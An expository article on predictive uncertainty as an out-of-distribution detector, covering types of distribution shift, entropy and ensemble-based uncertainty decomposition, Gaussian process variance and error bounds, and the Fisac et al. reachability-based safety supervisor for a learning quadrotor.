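# Predictive uncertainty as an out-of-distribution detector, and its use in safe learning-based control

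## What a model's uncertainty measures and what counts as an unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. It is useful because a trained model returns an answer for any input of the right format, but its measured accuracy holds only for inputs like those it was trained on. One widespread approach uses the model's own predictive uncertainty, which is roughly how widely its predictions spread over the possible outcomes. If the uncertainty is high, the system treats the input as unfamiliar and slows down, hands over to a simpler controller or calls a human. This matters in robotics because a robot that plans with a learned model of its own motion can crash on a single bad prediction.

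A fatal crash in 2018 illustrates the kind of situation such a detector is for. On the evening of March 18, a test car running Uber's developmental driving system killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. According to Fortune (2019), the car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times, and failed to predict that her path would cross the car's lane. The investigators found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

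That finding concerns the system's design and doesn't establish what the training data contained, so the crash isn't a proven case of an OOD input. But for several seconds the system gave one object a series of incompatible labels, which is the kind of evidence an uncertainty-based detector uses. A detector that raised an alarm at this inconsistency might have given the car more distance to brake.

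### Three ways the world can depart from the training data

A model predicts an outcome y from an input x. Its training data come from a joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) describes how often each input occurs and p(y | x) describes how the outcome depends on the input.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Pedestrians should still be labelled as pedestrians, but the contrast and brightness of the images have changed. Other causes of covariate shift include a blurred camera, heavier rain than the designers planned for, and a software module that uses Celsius inside a system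 that uses Fahrenheit.

A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs that is shown a picture of an airplane. The model has no correct label to give, so the best outcome is that something stops the system from using the model's answer.

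In the remaining case, p(x) stays the same but p(y | x) changes. The inputs look familiar but the outcomes have changed, which can be called a changed mapping. Tyre friction, which Hodge and colleagues mention as an example of altered dynamics, can cause this. At the same speed and steering angle, a car on worn tyres takes a different path through a bend.

Papers in this field define the same terms differently, which affects what their reported results mean. Hodge and colleagues use "concept shift" for a changed mapping, and group it with new classes under "semantic shifts". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reserves "semantic shift" for a change in the relation between input and target, and counts any difference in the joint distribution as OOD. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of changing data streams, calls a change in p(y | x) "real drift" and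 a change in p(x) "virtual drift". *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detectors for image classifiers, counts only new classes as OOD and treats covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, on the grounds that the classifier should cope with them. An alarm on a night-time photograph of a known class is therefore an error by the definition in *COOkeD*, but a success by the broader one in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*.

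Being rare is also different from being OOD. Li and colleagues point out that an outlier may come from a thin region of the training distribution, without any shift. Hodge and colleagues draw a related distinction using traffic signs. A Chinese sign in front of a car built for Europe is outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the makers claim safety. A rare European sign that appears in a handful of training images is inside that domain, but the model may never have learned it, so a safety engineer would want an alarm for both signs.

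An uncertainty score computed from the input cannot detect a change in the mapping from inputs to outputs that leaves the input distribution p(x) the same. Once training is over and the model is fixed, the score is a function s(x), so its distribution depends only on p(x). The scores therefore have the same distribution before and after the change, and any threshold raises alarms at the same rate. Improving the score would not help, because the input contains no information about the change.

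Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, injected artificial shifts into 11 years of data on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, a lending company. The study tracked four statistics that need no repayment outcomes: the distribution of the model's scores, the distribution of the input features, the entropy of the predictions and the distribution of the model's confidence. When the inputs shifted, a standard index of feature drift rose by as much as 1.84; industry practice treats a value above 0.2 as drift. When only p(y | x) changed, all four statistics, including the two uncertainty measures (entropy and confidence), moved by exactly zero in every time window. The algebra permits no other value, so this result is more a check on the software than a discovery (Solozobov presents it as a "structural verification"), but it is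 a useful numerical illustration.

One way around this is to hope that the inputs change along with the mapping. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that detectors without labels rely on this assumption and fail when it is false. The worn tyres may eventually put the car at an angle to the road that the training data never contained, and an input-based score could then rise, but the car would already be sliding. The other way is to wait for the outcome and compare it with the prediction. In consumer credit, that takes 12 to 36 months, according to Solozobov. A robot can measure its own motion moments after predicting it, and the 2019 safety framework by Fisac and colleagues uses such measurements for robots that learn while they operate.

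A model's predictions may or may not get worse when its inputs shift. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) observes that a change in p(x) alone can alter a model's error rate, because the new inputs may fall where the model was always weak. But Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every statistical test for drift was highly significant and none of the differences mattered to operations.

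### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. An example is the uncertainty about a photograph too blurred for anyone to tell whether it shows a cat or a dog. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. An example is the uncertainty about a sharp photograph of a breed that the training set barely covers.

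Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) argue in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that this split is a modelling convention, not an intrinsic property of the data. The same variability can be classified either way, depending on which features and class of models the modeller allows. If the blurred photograph came with a sound recording, a bark would show that the animal is a dog, and the apparently irreducible noise would be explained by a missing input.

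For classification, the usual way to compute the split needs several models that all fit the training data reasonably well. The measure is Shannon entropy, which for a prediction p over C classes is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the convention that *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) describes as typical. A certain prediction has entropy 0, and an even split between two classes has entropy 1. Suppose M models give predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for the same input, and let $\bar p$ be their plain average. Then

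$$H(\bar p) \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) \;+\; I$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the individual models, represents the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, and represents the epistemic part. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), which traces the idea to MacKay's 1992 work, describes I as how much knowing the right model parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. If all the models agree, knowing which one is right would not reduce this uncertainty, so I is zero. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) gives the same decomposition for a finite set of models, with averages in place of expectations.

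Two models and two classes are enough to see it work:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 80/20 | 20/80 | 50/50 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows have the same averaged prediction and the same total entropy, one bit. If both models predict 50/50, the whole bit is aleatoric. If one predicts 100/0 and the other 0/100, neither prediction has any entropy, and the whole bit comes from their disagreement. The average alone doesn't distinguish these cases, which is why Gillis and Trappenberg warn against using only total entropy to detect unfamiliar inputs, since it also rises on ordinary blurred photographs.

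The 80/20 row shows a weakness in the formula. The two models favour opposite classes, yet the decomposition attributes just over a quarter of the uncertainty to their disagreement. Gillis and Trappenberg report this as a known fault: mutual information stays low when the models' predictions are spread out but distinct. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adds that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and cites evidence that existing estimators of it perform almost at random once the data contain appreciable noise. Its preferred alternative is to split the variance of each class probability. In the 80/20 case, the total variance is 0.25 and the epistemic part is 0.09. The epistemic share is therefore somewhat larger, at 36%, but most of the uncertainty still counts as aleatoric.

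Robots mostly predict quantities rather than classes, and for quantities the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty uses variances. Each model in the ensemble outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. If one model predicts a sideways wind force of 2 newtons and another predicts 4, each with variance 0.25, the aleatoric part is 0.25, the epistemic part is 1, and the total is 1.25.

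### From a score to a detector

Any of these quantities can serve as an uncertainty score, a single number per input. A detector combines the score with a threshold. It flags an input as OOD if the score is above the threshold and otherwise accepts it as familiar. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the choice of score is largely independent of the method that produced the predictions. To test a detector, researchers typically train a classifier on one image collection, mix held-out images from that collection with images from another, and see how well the score separates the two.

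Suppose that ten of 20 familiar inputs score 0.1, nine score 0.3 and one, perhaps a bad photograph, scores 0.8. Suppose also that five OOD inputs score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Pairing each of the five OOD inputs with each of the 20 familiar ones gives 100 pairs. The OOD input at 0.2 outscores ten of the familiar inputs, those at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 outscore 19 each, and the one at 0.9 outscores all 20. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 87 of the 100 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.87. A score that carries no information gets 0.5, and so must any score computed from the input alone when only the mapping from inputs to outputs has changed.

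FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. In this example, a threshold of 0.3 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar inputs. It also accepts one of the five OOD inputs, the one at 0.2, so FPR@95 is 20%. The name confuses people because "positive" here means "familiar". An engineer who thinks of the detector as an alarm would call these false positives misses.

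A detector can have a high AUROC and a poor FPR@95. Suppose that each of the five OOD inputs outscored exactly 18 of the 20 familiar ones. The AUROC would be 0.90, better than before. But a threshold that accepts 19 familiar inputs would sit above all five OOD scores, so the detector would miss all five and FPR@95 would be 100%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a deployed system uses only one. This is a good reason to follow Hodge and colleagues, who want requirements to specify a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate rather than just "a robust OOD detector".

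If a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, a car that checks ten camera frames a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Too many requests for help can themselves be a hazard. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a December power cut that hit nearly one-third of San Francisco. The company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog that slowed responses, according to the passage of Waymo's post that Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reproduces. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported taxis freezing and causing traffic jams. Whether or not an uncertainty score triggers Waymo's requests, a system that used one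 would face the same difficulty, because a shift in the environment reaches every vehicle at once and sets off their alarms together.

A better threshold cannot fix a score that ranks inputs wrongly. Gillis and Trappenberg argue for epistemic scores on the grounds that epistemic uncertainty should be highest on OOD inputs. The last row of the table shows how that can fail. Two models that both assign 100% to "cat" have zero uncertainty of either kind, even if the picture shows an airplane. Whether such agreement is likely on an unfamiliar input depends on how the models extend their predictions beyond the training data, which the decomposition does not specify.

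## Gaussian processes: how predicted variance grows away from the data

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its rule for extending predictions beyond the data is explicit. The user chooses in advance how strongly the function's values at any two inputs depend on each other. A short formula then uses that choice and the locations of the data to calculate the uncertainty at every other input.

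### From a prior to a posterior

Suppose a drone must fly alongside a bridge in a steady wind. Its engineers want to predict the sideways wind force f(x), in newtons, at each position x, in metres. The textbook chapter *Regression* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the forces at all positions along the bridge.

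Two functions determine the distribution. The mean function gives the expected force at each position before any measurement, and modellers usually set it to zero. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the forces at two positions. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, also called the Gaussian or RBF kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

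The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the force at any position before any measurements. The length scale ℓ is roughly how far one has to move before the force can change much. Both are hyperparameters, which are parameters the modeller fixes or fits before making predictions.

Each measurement is the true force plus independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. One could now draw a huge number of functions from the prior and throw away those that disagree with the measurements. Because everything is Gaussian, two formulas give the result of that procedure exactly. For N measurements $y$ and a new position $x_*$, the posterior mean and variance are

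$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

The matrix K holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured positions, the vector $k_*$ holds those between the new position and each measured one, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measured values. The variance starts at its prior value, and each measurement that covaries with the force at $x_*$ reduces it. This variance is epistemic because it describes uncertainty about the force itself. The variance for the next sensor reading also includes the aleatoric part, $\sigma_n^2$.

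### One measurement under different kernels

Take a single measurement at x = 0, with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The variance at distance d is then

$$\sigma^2(d) = 1 - \frac{k(d)^2}{1.01}$$

With a length scale of 1 m, the kernel value at a distance of 1 m is $e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.61. Its square is 0.37, and the variance is 0.64. The table gives the same calculation for other distances and kernels.

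| Distance from the measurement | Squared-exponential, ℓ = 1 m | Squared-exponential, ℓ = 3 m | Periodic, period 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 m | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| 3 m | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 9 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Given the same measurement, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the position 1 m away as novel if the length scale is 1 m, but accept it as familiar if the length scale is 3 m. The right answer depends on the wind, for example on whether the bridge's pylons break it up every metre or so.

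The predicted variance also never exceeds the signal variance. Under either squared-exponential kernel, the score is practically the same at 9 m and 900 m. This is harmless for a detector, which only needs to raise an alarm at both. But it matters if the engineers use the variance to decide how much force the drone must withstand. A signal variance of 1 implies forces within about ±2 newtons almost everywhere, so 10-newton gusts on some stretch of the bridge would be far outside the predicted range.

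D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, explain why the squared-exponential kernel suits OOD detection. Its prior variance is the same everywhere, and the amount subtracted from it to get the posterior variance resembles a kernel density estimate, which estimates p(x) by placing a small bump on each data point. The posterior variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs. They warn that the density estimate probably gets much worse as the number of input dimensions grows. The argument also holds only for kernels with constant prior variance and values that fall with the distance between inputs, and the kernels implied by wide neural networks need not have either property.

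A straight line through the origin, f(x) = wx with unknown slope w, is a Gaussian process that breaks both conditions. Rasmussen and Williams note that its uncertainty grows with the magnitude of the input, which is not the same as distance from the data. If the only measurement is at x = 3 m, the variance at x = −3 m, 6 m away, is as low as at the measurement.

The table's last column shows a more tempting mistake. Duvenaud's *The Kernel Cookbook* gives the periodic kernel, for functions that repeat with period p. For two positions a distance d apart, its value is

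$$k(d) = \sigma_f^2\, e^{-2s^2/\ell^2}, \qquad s = \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi d}{p}\right)$$

One full period from the measurement, the sine is zero, so the kernel value and the variance are the same as at the measurement. Positions 3 m and 9 m away therefore count as familiar although nobody has measured there, while the position 1 m away counts as novel. The table uses ℓ = 1, which has no unit in this kernel.

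An engineer might have good reasons to choose this kernel, such as evenly spaced pylons. D'Angelo and Henning fitted both kernels to data with a periodic structure. The periodic one had the lower mean squared error on held-out data, 0.014 against 0.029 (with wide error ranges), but its uncertainty no longer reflected where the training inputs lay. If the wind really repeats, the low variance at 9 m correctly reflects how well the force there can be predicted. But it comes from the assumption of periodicity, so it isn't evidence that anyone has collected data there. D'Angelo and Henning argue that there is a general trade-off, in which prior knowledge that helps a model generalise can also remove its uncertainty on OOD inputs.

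### The variance ignores the measured values

The measured values y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. With fixed hyperparameters, the variance depends only on where the measurements were taken.

Suppose the drone takes two readings at x = 0. The variance there falls to 0.005 whether the readings are both 1.0 newtons or are 1.0 and 5.0 newtons. The assumed noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 newtons, so a gap of 4 newtons is 28 times the standard deviation of the difference between two readings. Something is clearly wrong with the model or the sensor, but the variance is the same as when the readings agree. Like any score computed from inputs alone, the variance would also stay the same if the wind itself changed.

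This property lets engineers calculate before a flight how much a planned set of measurements would reduce the variance.

The measured values do have an indirect influence if the engineers use them to fit the hyperparameters. The usual method is to maximise the log marginal likelihood, the log probability of the measurements once all possible functions have been averaged out:

$$\log p(y \mid X) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left|K+\sigma_n^2 I\right| \;-\; \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi$$

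The first term measures how well the model fits the data, and the second penalises flexibility. With one measurement, however, K is the single number k(0, 0) = 1 whatever the length scale. The likelihood is therefore identical for length scales of 1 m, 3 m and 300 m, so we can't use the data to choose between the first two columns of the table.

More data usually improve the length-scale estimate, but slowly. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, point out that when there are few data, both short and long length scales fit the measurements well. The likelihood then has a flat peak, and its maximum may lie at a length scale that is too long.

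### When the interval deserves trust

The usual interval is the predicted mean plus or minus two standard deviations. It contains the true value at a given input with about 95% probability if the model is right, which requires a suitable kernel, well-fitted hyperparameters and a correct noise model.

Noise is the easiest of these to get wrong without noticing. If the real noise variance is 1 rather than the assumed 0.01, the interval at the measured position is still about ±0.2 newtons, while the typical error of the mean is about 1 newton. Repeating the measurement doesn't help if the errors are correlated. A hundred readings at x = 0 reduce the predicted standard deviation to 0.01, but if the sensor always reads half a newton too high, the mean stays too high by the same amount.

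Capone and colleagues measured how often test outcomes fall outside the intervals predicted by fitted Gaussian processes. They used an interval of 1.41 standard deviations either side of the mean, so about 16% of outcomes would fall outside it if the model were correct. On the Sarcos data, which describe a robot arm's motion using 21 inputs, 98% of test outcomes fell outside the standard method's intervals with 850 training points, and 97% with 10,000. Noise in the test outcomes may explain part of this, because their formula compares noisy outcomes with the uncertainty about the function alone. On data about wine quality, only 4% fell outside, so the standard method's intervals were, if anything, too wide.

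Their remedy is to compute which length scales are plausible given the data and use the variance for the shortest. In the bridge example, if anything between 1 m and 3 m is plausible, they would use the 1 m column. This reduced the misses on the Sarcos data to 8% and 1%. On Boston house prices with 450 training points, it still missed 35%, compared with 48% for the standard method. The scaling factor that their theorem requires was impractically large, so the experiments used a conventional constant. The results therefore support using the shorter length scale as a rule of thumb, but do not test the guarantee.

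Capone and colleagues also simulated a one-link robot arm whose controller reacts more strongly where the variance is higher. With ten training points, their version kept the tracking error within the specified limit, but the standard version did not.

A short fitted length scale can indicate a poor choice of kernel. *The Kernel Cookbook* explains that the smallest wiggle in a function usually determines the fitted length scale, so one rough patch can spoil extrapolation in all the smooth regions. If the fitted value keeps shrinking as data are added, no single length scale describes the function, and the kernel is probably wrong.

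### Bounds for every function in a class

Even a correct 95% interval applies to one input at a time. A moving robot needs its model to be right everywhere it might go, which takes a larger multiplier on the predicted standard deviation. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calculates this multiplier for a simulated system with two state variables, one control input and 100 noise-free observations. For 90% coverage of the two-dimensional velocity at a single point, the multiplier would be about 2.1. Covering every point of a grid at once with the same probability required 4.73, and the paper's formula for the whole continuous domain gave 6.45. The wider intervals reduced the share of truly safe states that the calculation could certify as safe from 74.6% to 63.0%.

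This guarantee is still Bayesian because it assumes that the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, whose hyperparameters Oh and colleagues treat as fixed after fitting. But the wind along a particular bridge, or the friction in a particular joint, is one fixed function, so an engineer might prefer a bound that holds for every function in some class, without assuming how likely each one is.

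Such bounds use the kernel to define the class. The kernel's function space, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), contains all weighted sums of kernel bumps, $g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x, x_i)$, together with their limits. The size of such a sum is its norm:

$$\|g\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j)}$$

*Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) interprets the norm as a measure of complexity, since high-frequency variation increases it. The kernel's hyperparameters determine what counts as high-frequency. For example, a bump of width 1 m has norm 1 under a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1 m. With a length scale of 3 m, the same bump lies outside the kernel's function space and has no finite norm.

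Without noise, the bound is simple. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give it as

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \;\le\; \sigma(x)\sqrt{\|f\|_k^2 - \|\mu\|_k^2} \;\le\; \sigma(x)\,\|f\|_k$$

Here σ(x) is the noise-free posterior standard deviation introduced earlier. It appears again because, as Kanagawa and colleagues (2025) show in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, it equals the largest error the posterior mean can make at x on any function of norm 1.

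Suppose the drone measures exactly 1 newton at x = 0, the length scale is 1 m, and the engineers know that the norm is at most 2. At a distance of 1 m, the mean is 0.61 and σ is 0.80. The simpler bound is ±1.59, and the tighter one, which uses the measured value, is ±1.38. The Bayesian 95% interval is ±1.56. The widths are similar only because 2 is close to 1.96, and they mean different things. The norm-based bounds hold at every position at once for every function whose norm is at most 2. If the limit on the norm were 5, the simpler bound would be ±3.98, but the Bayesian interval would not change.

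With noise, the guarantee becomes probabilistic again, but only because the noise is random. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, prove a bound of the form |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x). It holds for all x with probability at least 1 − δ, where

$$\beta = B + R\sqrt{\log\det(K + \lambda I) - 2\log\delta}$$

B is an upper limit on the norm of f. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. λ is the noise variance assumed in the regression, which need not match the real one; this form of the formula is for λ of at least 1. In simulations with 50 measurements, β was 4.20 for a 10% chance of failure and only 4.88 for a 0.01% chance.

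The same experiments also tested the effect of a wrong length scale. When the regression used 0.2 and the true functions had 0.5, the bound held in every run. Fiedler and colleagues explain that a shorter length scale allows more complex functions, so the true function still belongs to the class (though B must then limit its norm under the shorter scale, which can be larger). With the two values swapped, the bound failed more often than it should for 2 of the 50 test functions at δ = 10%, and for 13 of them at δ = 0.01%. These failures appeared with only one method of generating test functions, and a test that used only the other, more common method would have missed them.

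Fiedler and colleagues also derive a bound that allows for an error in the kernel. It held in every run, but its average width was about 95. For a function of norm 2, such as the one they plot, the norm alone restricts the values to between −2 and 2, a range of width 4.

The most awkward requirement is B, the limit on the norm. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) still assumes that this limit and the kernel are known. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) allows correlated noise, such as that from a biased sensor, by assuming a limit on the noise's total energy, but lists its dependence on the kernel and the norm among its remaining weaknesses. Practitioners usually deal with both empirically. Many use a constant multiplier instead of the theoretical one, which voids the guarantee, although Capone and colleagues remark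 that most such algorithms have worked satisfactorily in practice.

Data alone can't determine B, because any upper limit on the norm requires an assumption about what happens between the measurements. With noise-free data, the posterior mean is the function of smallest norm that fits the data, so its norm is always an underestimate. The drone's single reading of 1 newton gives a norm of 1, even if there is a strong gust 5 m further on. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for an algorithm that estimates the limit from data. A year later, Wenzel and colleagues still knew of no reliable estimation method with a solid theoretical foundation.

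Their own method measures the function on finer and finer grids, computes the norm of the fitted function each time, and extrapolates to an infinitely fine grid. The extrapolation relies on a theorem about how fast the remaining gap shrinks for sufficiently smooth functions. The theorem covers Matérn kernels, a family that produces rougher functions, but not the squared-exponential kernel. The method also requires noise-free measurements anywhere in the domain. Engineers can get these for a function they evaluate on a computer, but a drone would have to fly through the gust to measure it, before anyone knows whether flying there is safe.

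In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017; journal version 2019) take the Bayesian approach of deriving the disturbance bound from a Gaussian process. The robot tests this bound against new measurements as it moves.

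## How Fisac et al. turn uncertainty into a region where a robot may act freely

A robot that learns by trial and error has to take some actions whose results it can't predict well, and a single bad action can destroy the robot. The framework of Fisac and colleagues lets any learning algorithm control the robot, even one that still performs poorly, and adds a supervisor that overrides the algorithm only where a crash might otherwise become unavoidable. The supervisor overrides it earlier where the Gaussian process's predictions are uncertain.

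### The robot and the unknown part of its motion

The robot's state x must stay inside a constraint set K. In the flight experiments, the robot was a quadrotor (a small helicopter with four rotors) that learned to control its height in a room. Its state consisted of its altitude $x_1$ and its vertical velocity $x_2$, and K contained all states with an altitude between 0 m, the floor, and 2.8 m, the ceiling. The model of its motion was

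$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = k_T u + k_0 + g + d(x)$$

Here u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1, and g is gravity (−9.8 m/s²). The researchers measured the constants $k_T$ and $k_0$ on the ground, using a scale to see how much of the vehicle's weight the rotors lifted at different commands. The last term, d(x), is the disturbance, which includes every influence on the acceleration that the model leaves out, such as the airflow close to the floor.

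The method assumes that sensors measure the complete state, and that the disturbance depends only on the state and changes at a limited rate as the state changes. A gust that comes and goes violates the assumption that only the state matters, because the quadrotor would accelerate differently on two visits to the same altitude at the same speed. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as another input to the Gaussian process, so that measurements lose influence as they age. They also assume that the disturbance doesn't depend on the thrust command, but only to simplify the presentation.

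Safety analyses of this kind traditionally relied on disturbance limits that engineers fixed beforehand. Wide limits leave the robot little room to learn, but narrow ones may be wrong, which would invalidate the safety guarantee. In *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, Gillula and Tomlin (2012) had a quadrotor learn the limits from its flight data and periodically recompute the region where it could fly safely. In *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues (2014) objected that this approach had no principled way to handle outliers and measurement noise, or to extrapolate to states without data. They used a Gaussian process instead and compared its predictions with measurements during the flight. The framework described here is a later version by the same six researchers. Its main addition is that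 the robot tracks the probability that its disturbance limits are still correct, whereas the 2014 version used only the distance between the measured disturbance and the limits.

### From measured accelerations to a disturbance bound

The robot measures the disturbance by subtracting the acceleration its model predicts from the acceleration it observes. For example, if the model predicts an upward acceleration of 1.0 m/s² at the current thrust but the quadrotor accelerates at only 0.6 m/s², the disturbance at this altitude and speed is −0.4 m/s².

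These measurements are noisy because the robot estimates its acceleration from changes in velocity. If two velocity readings taken a thirtieth of a second apart are each wrong by 0.01 m/s, in opposite directions, the estimated acceleration is wrong by 0.6 m/s². The Gaussian process accounts for this noise. Fisac and colleagues use the squared-exponential kernel with one length scale for altitude and another for velocity, and refit the hyperparameters whenever they compute a new bound.

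The posterior formulas of the previous section then give a mean $\bar d(x)$ and a standard deviation σ(x) for the disturbance at every point on a grid of states. The disturbance bound is the interval

$$\hat{\mathcal D}(x) = \left[\,\bar d(x) - z\,\sigma(x),\;\; \bar d(x) + z\,\sigma(x)\,\right]$$

The designer chooses the probability p that the disturbance at any one state lies inside this interval, and p determines z. In the flights that used a learned bound, p was 0.95, so z was 1.96. If the disturbance has several components, each gets its own independent Gaussian process, and the bound is a box with one interval per component. Each interval must then be wider for the box to contain the disturbance with probability p. For a wind with three components and p = 0.95, z would be 2.39.

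The interval is centred on the predicted mean, which may not be zero. If the quadrotor usually loses 0.5 m/s² of lift at some altitude in the data, and zσ is 0.3 m/s² there, the interval is −0.8 to −0.2 m/s², so the supervisor has to allow for a loss of up to 0.8 m/s² but not for any gain.

### The safety function and the override

A robot can be inside its constraint set and still be unable to stay there, so knowing how strong the disturbance might be at each state isn't enough to say which states are safe. *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Akametalu, 2018) gives the example of a car approaching a yellow traffic light. For some combinations of speed and distance, the car can neither stop in time nor clear the intersection before the light turns red. Reachability analysis finds these unsafe states and, for every other state, gives the action that keeps the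 robot safe.

Fisac and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats the problem as a game between the controller and the disturbance. Let l(x) be the distance from the state x to the edge of the constraint set, with a negative sign outside the set. For a quadrotor close to the floor, this is simply its altitude. The score of a flight is the smallest value that l takes at any time, so a single moment below the floor makes the score negative. The controller picks thrust commands to make the score as large as possible, and the disturbance takes whatever values inside the bound make it as small as possible. The safety function is the score when both sides play optimally from the state x:

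$$V(x) = \inf_{\beta}\;\sup_{u(\cdot)}\;\inf_{t \ge 0}\; l\big(\xi(t)\big)$$

Here ξ(t) is the state at time t, u(·) is the sequence of commands, and β is a rule that selects the disturbance at each moment from the commands given so far, including the present one. This gives the disturbance a slight advantage over the controller. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that a guarantee has to cover the worst possible wind for whatever the controller does, because that wind could occur by chance even though wind does not really react to the controller.

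A computer can calculate V by repeatedly updating its value at every point on a grid of states. Fisac and colleagues solve a differential equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. The version in Akametalu's thesis, which uses short time steps Δt, is easier to follow. It starts with $V_0(x) = l(x)$ and repeats

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\;\; \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\; V_k\big(x + \Delta t\, f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}$$

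where f(x, u, d) is the rate of change of the state and d ranges over the disturbance bound. After one update, V is negative at states from which the disturbance can push the robot out of the constraint set within one time step. After k updates, it is negative at states from which this can happen within k steps. The calculation ends when further updates no longer change anything.

The safe set contains all states where V is zero or more. The same calculation gives the safe policy κ\*(x), which is the command that makes V rise fastest, or fall slowest, under the worst disturbance in the bound. For a quadrotor falling towards the floor, that command is full thrust. While V is above zero, the robot carries out any command from the learning algorithm. When V drops to zero, it carries out κ\*(x) instead.

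Intervening at the boundary is enough because the state changes continuously, so the robot can't leave the safe set without crossing the boundary. Inside the set, the learner may do anything, including switching off the rotors. At the boundary, the supervisor could change the learner's command only as much as safety requires, but Fisac and colleagues prefer κ\* because it moves the robot away from the boundary as fast as the model allows, which helps if the model is slightly wrong.

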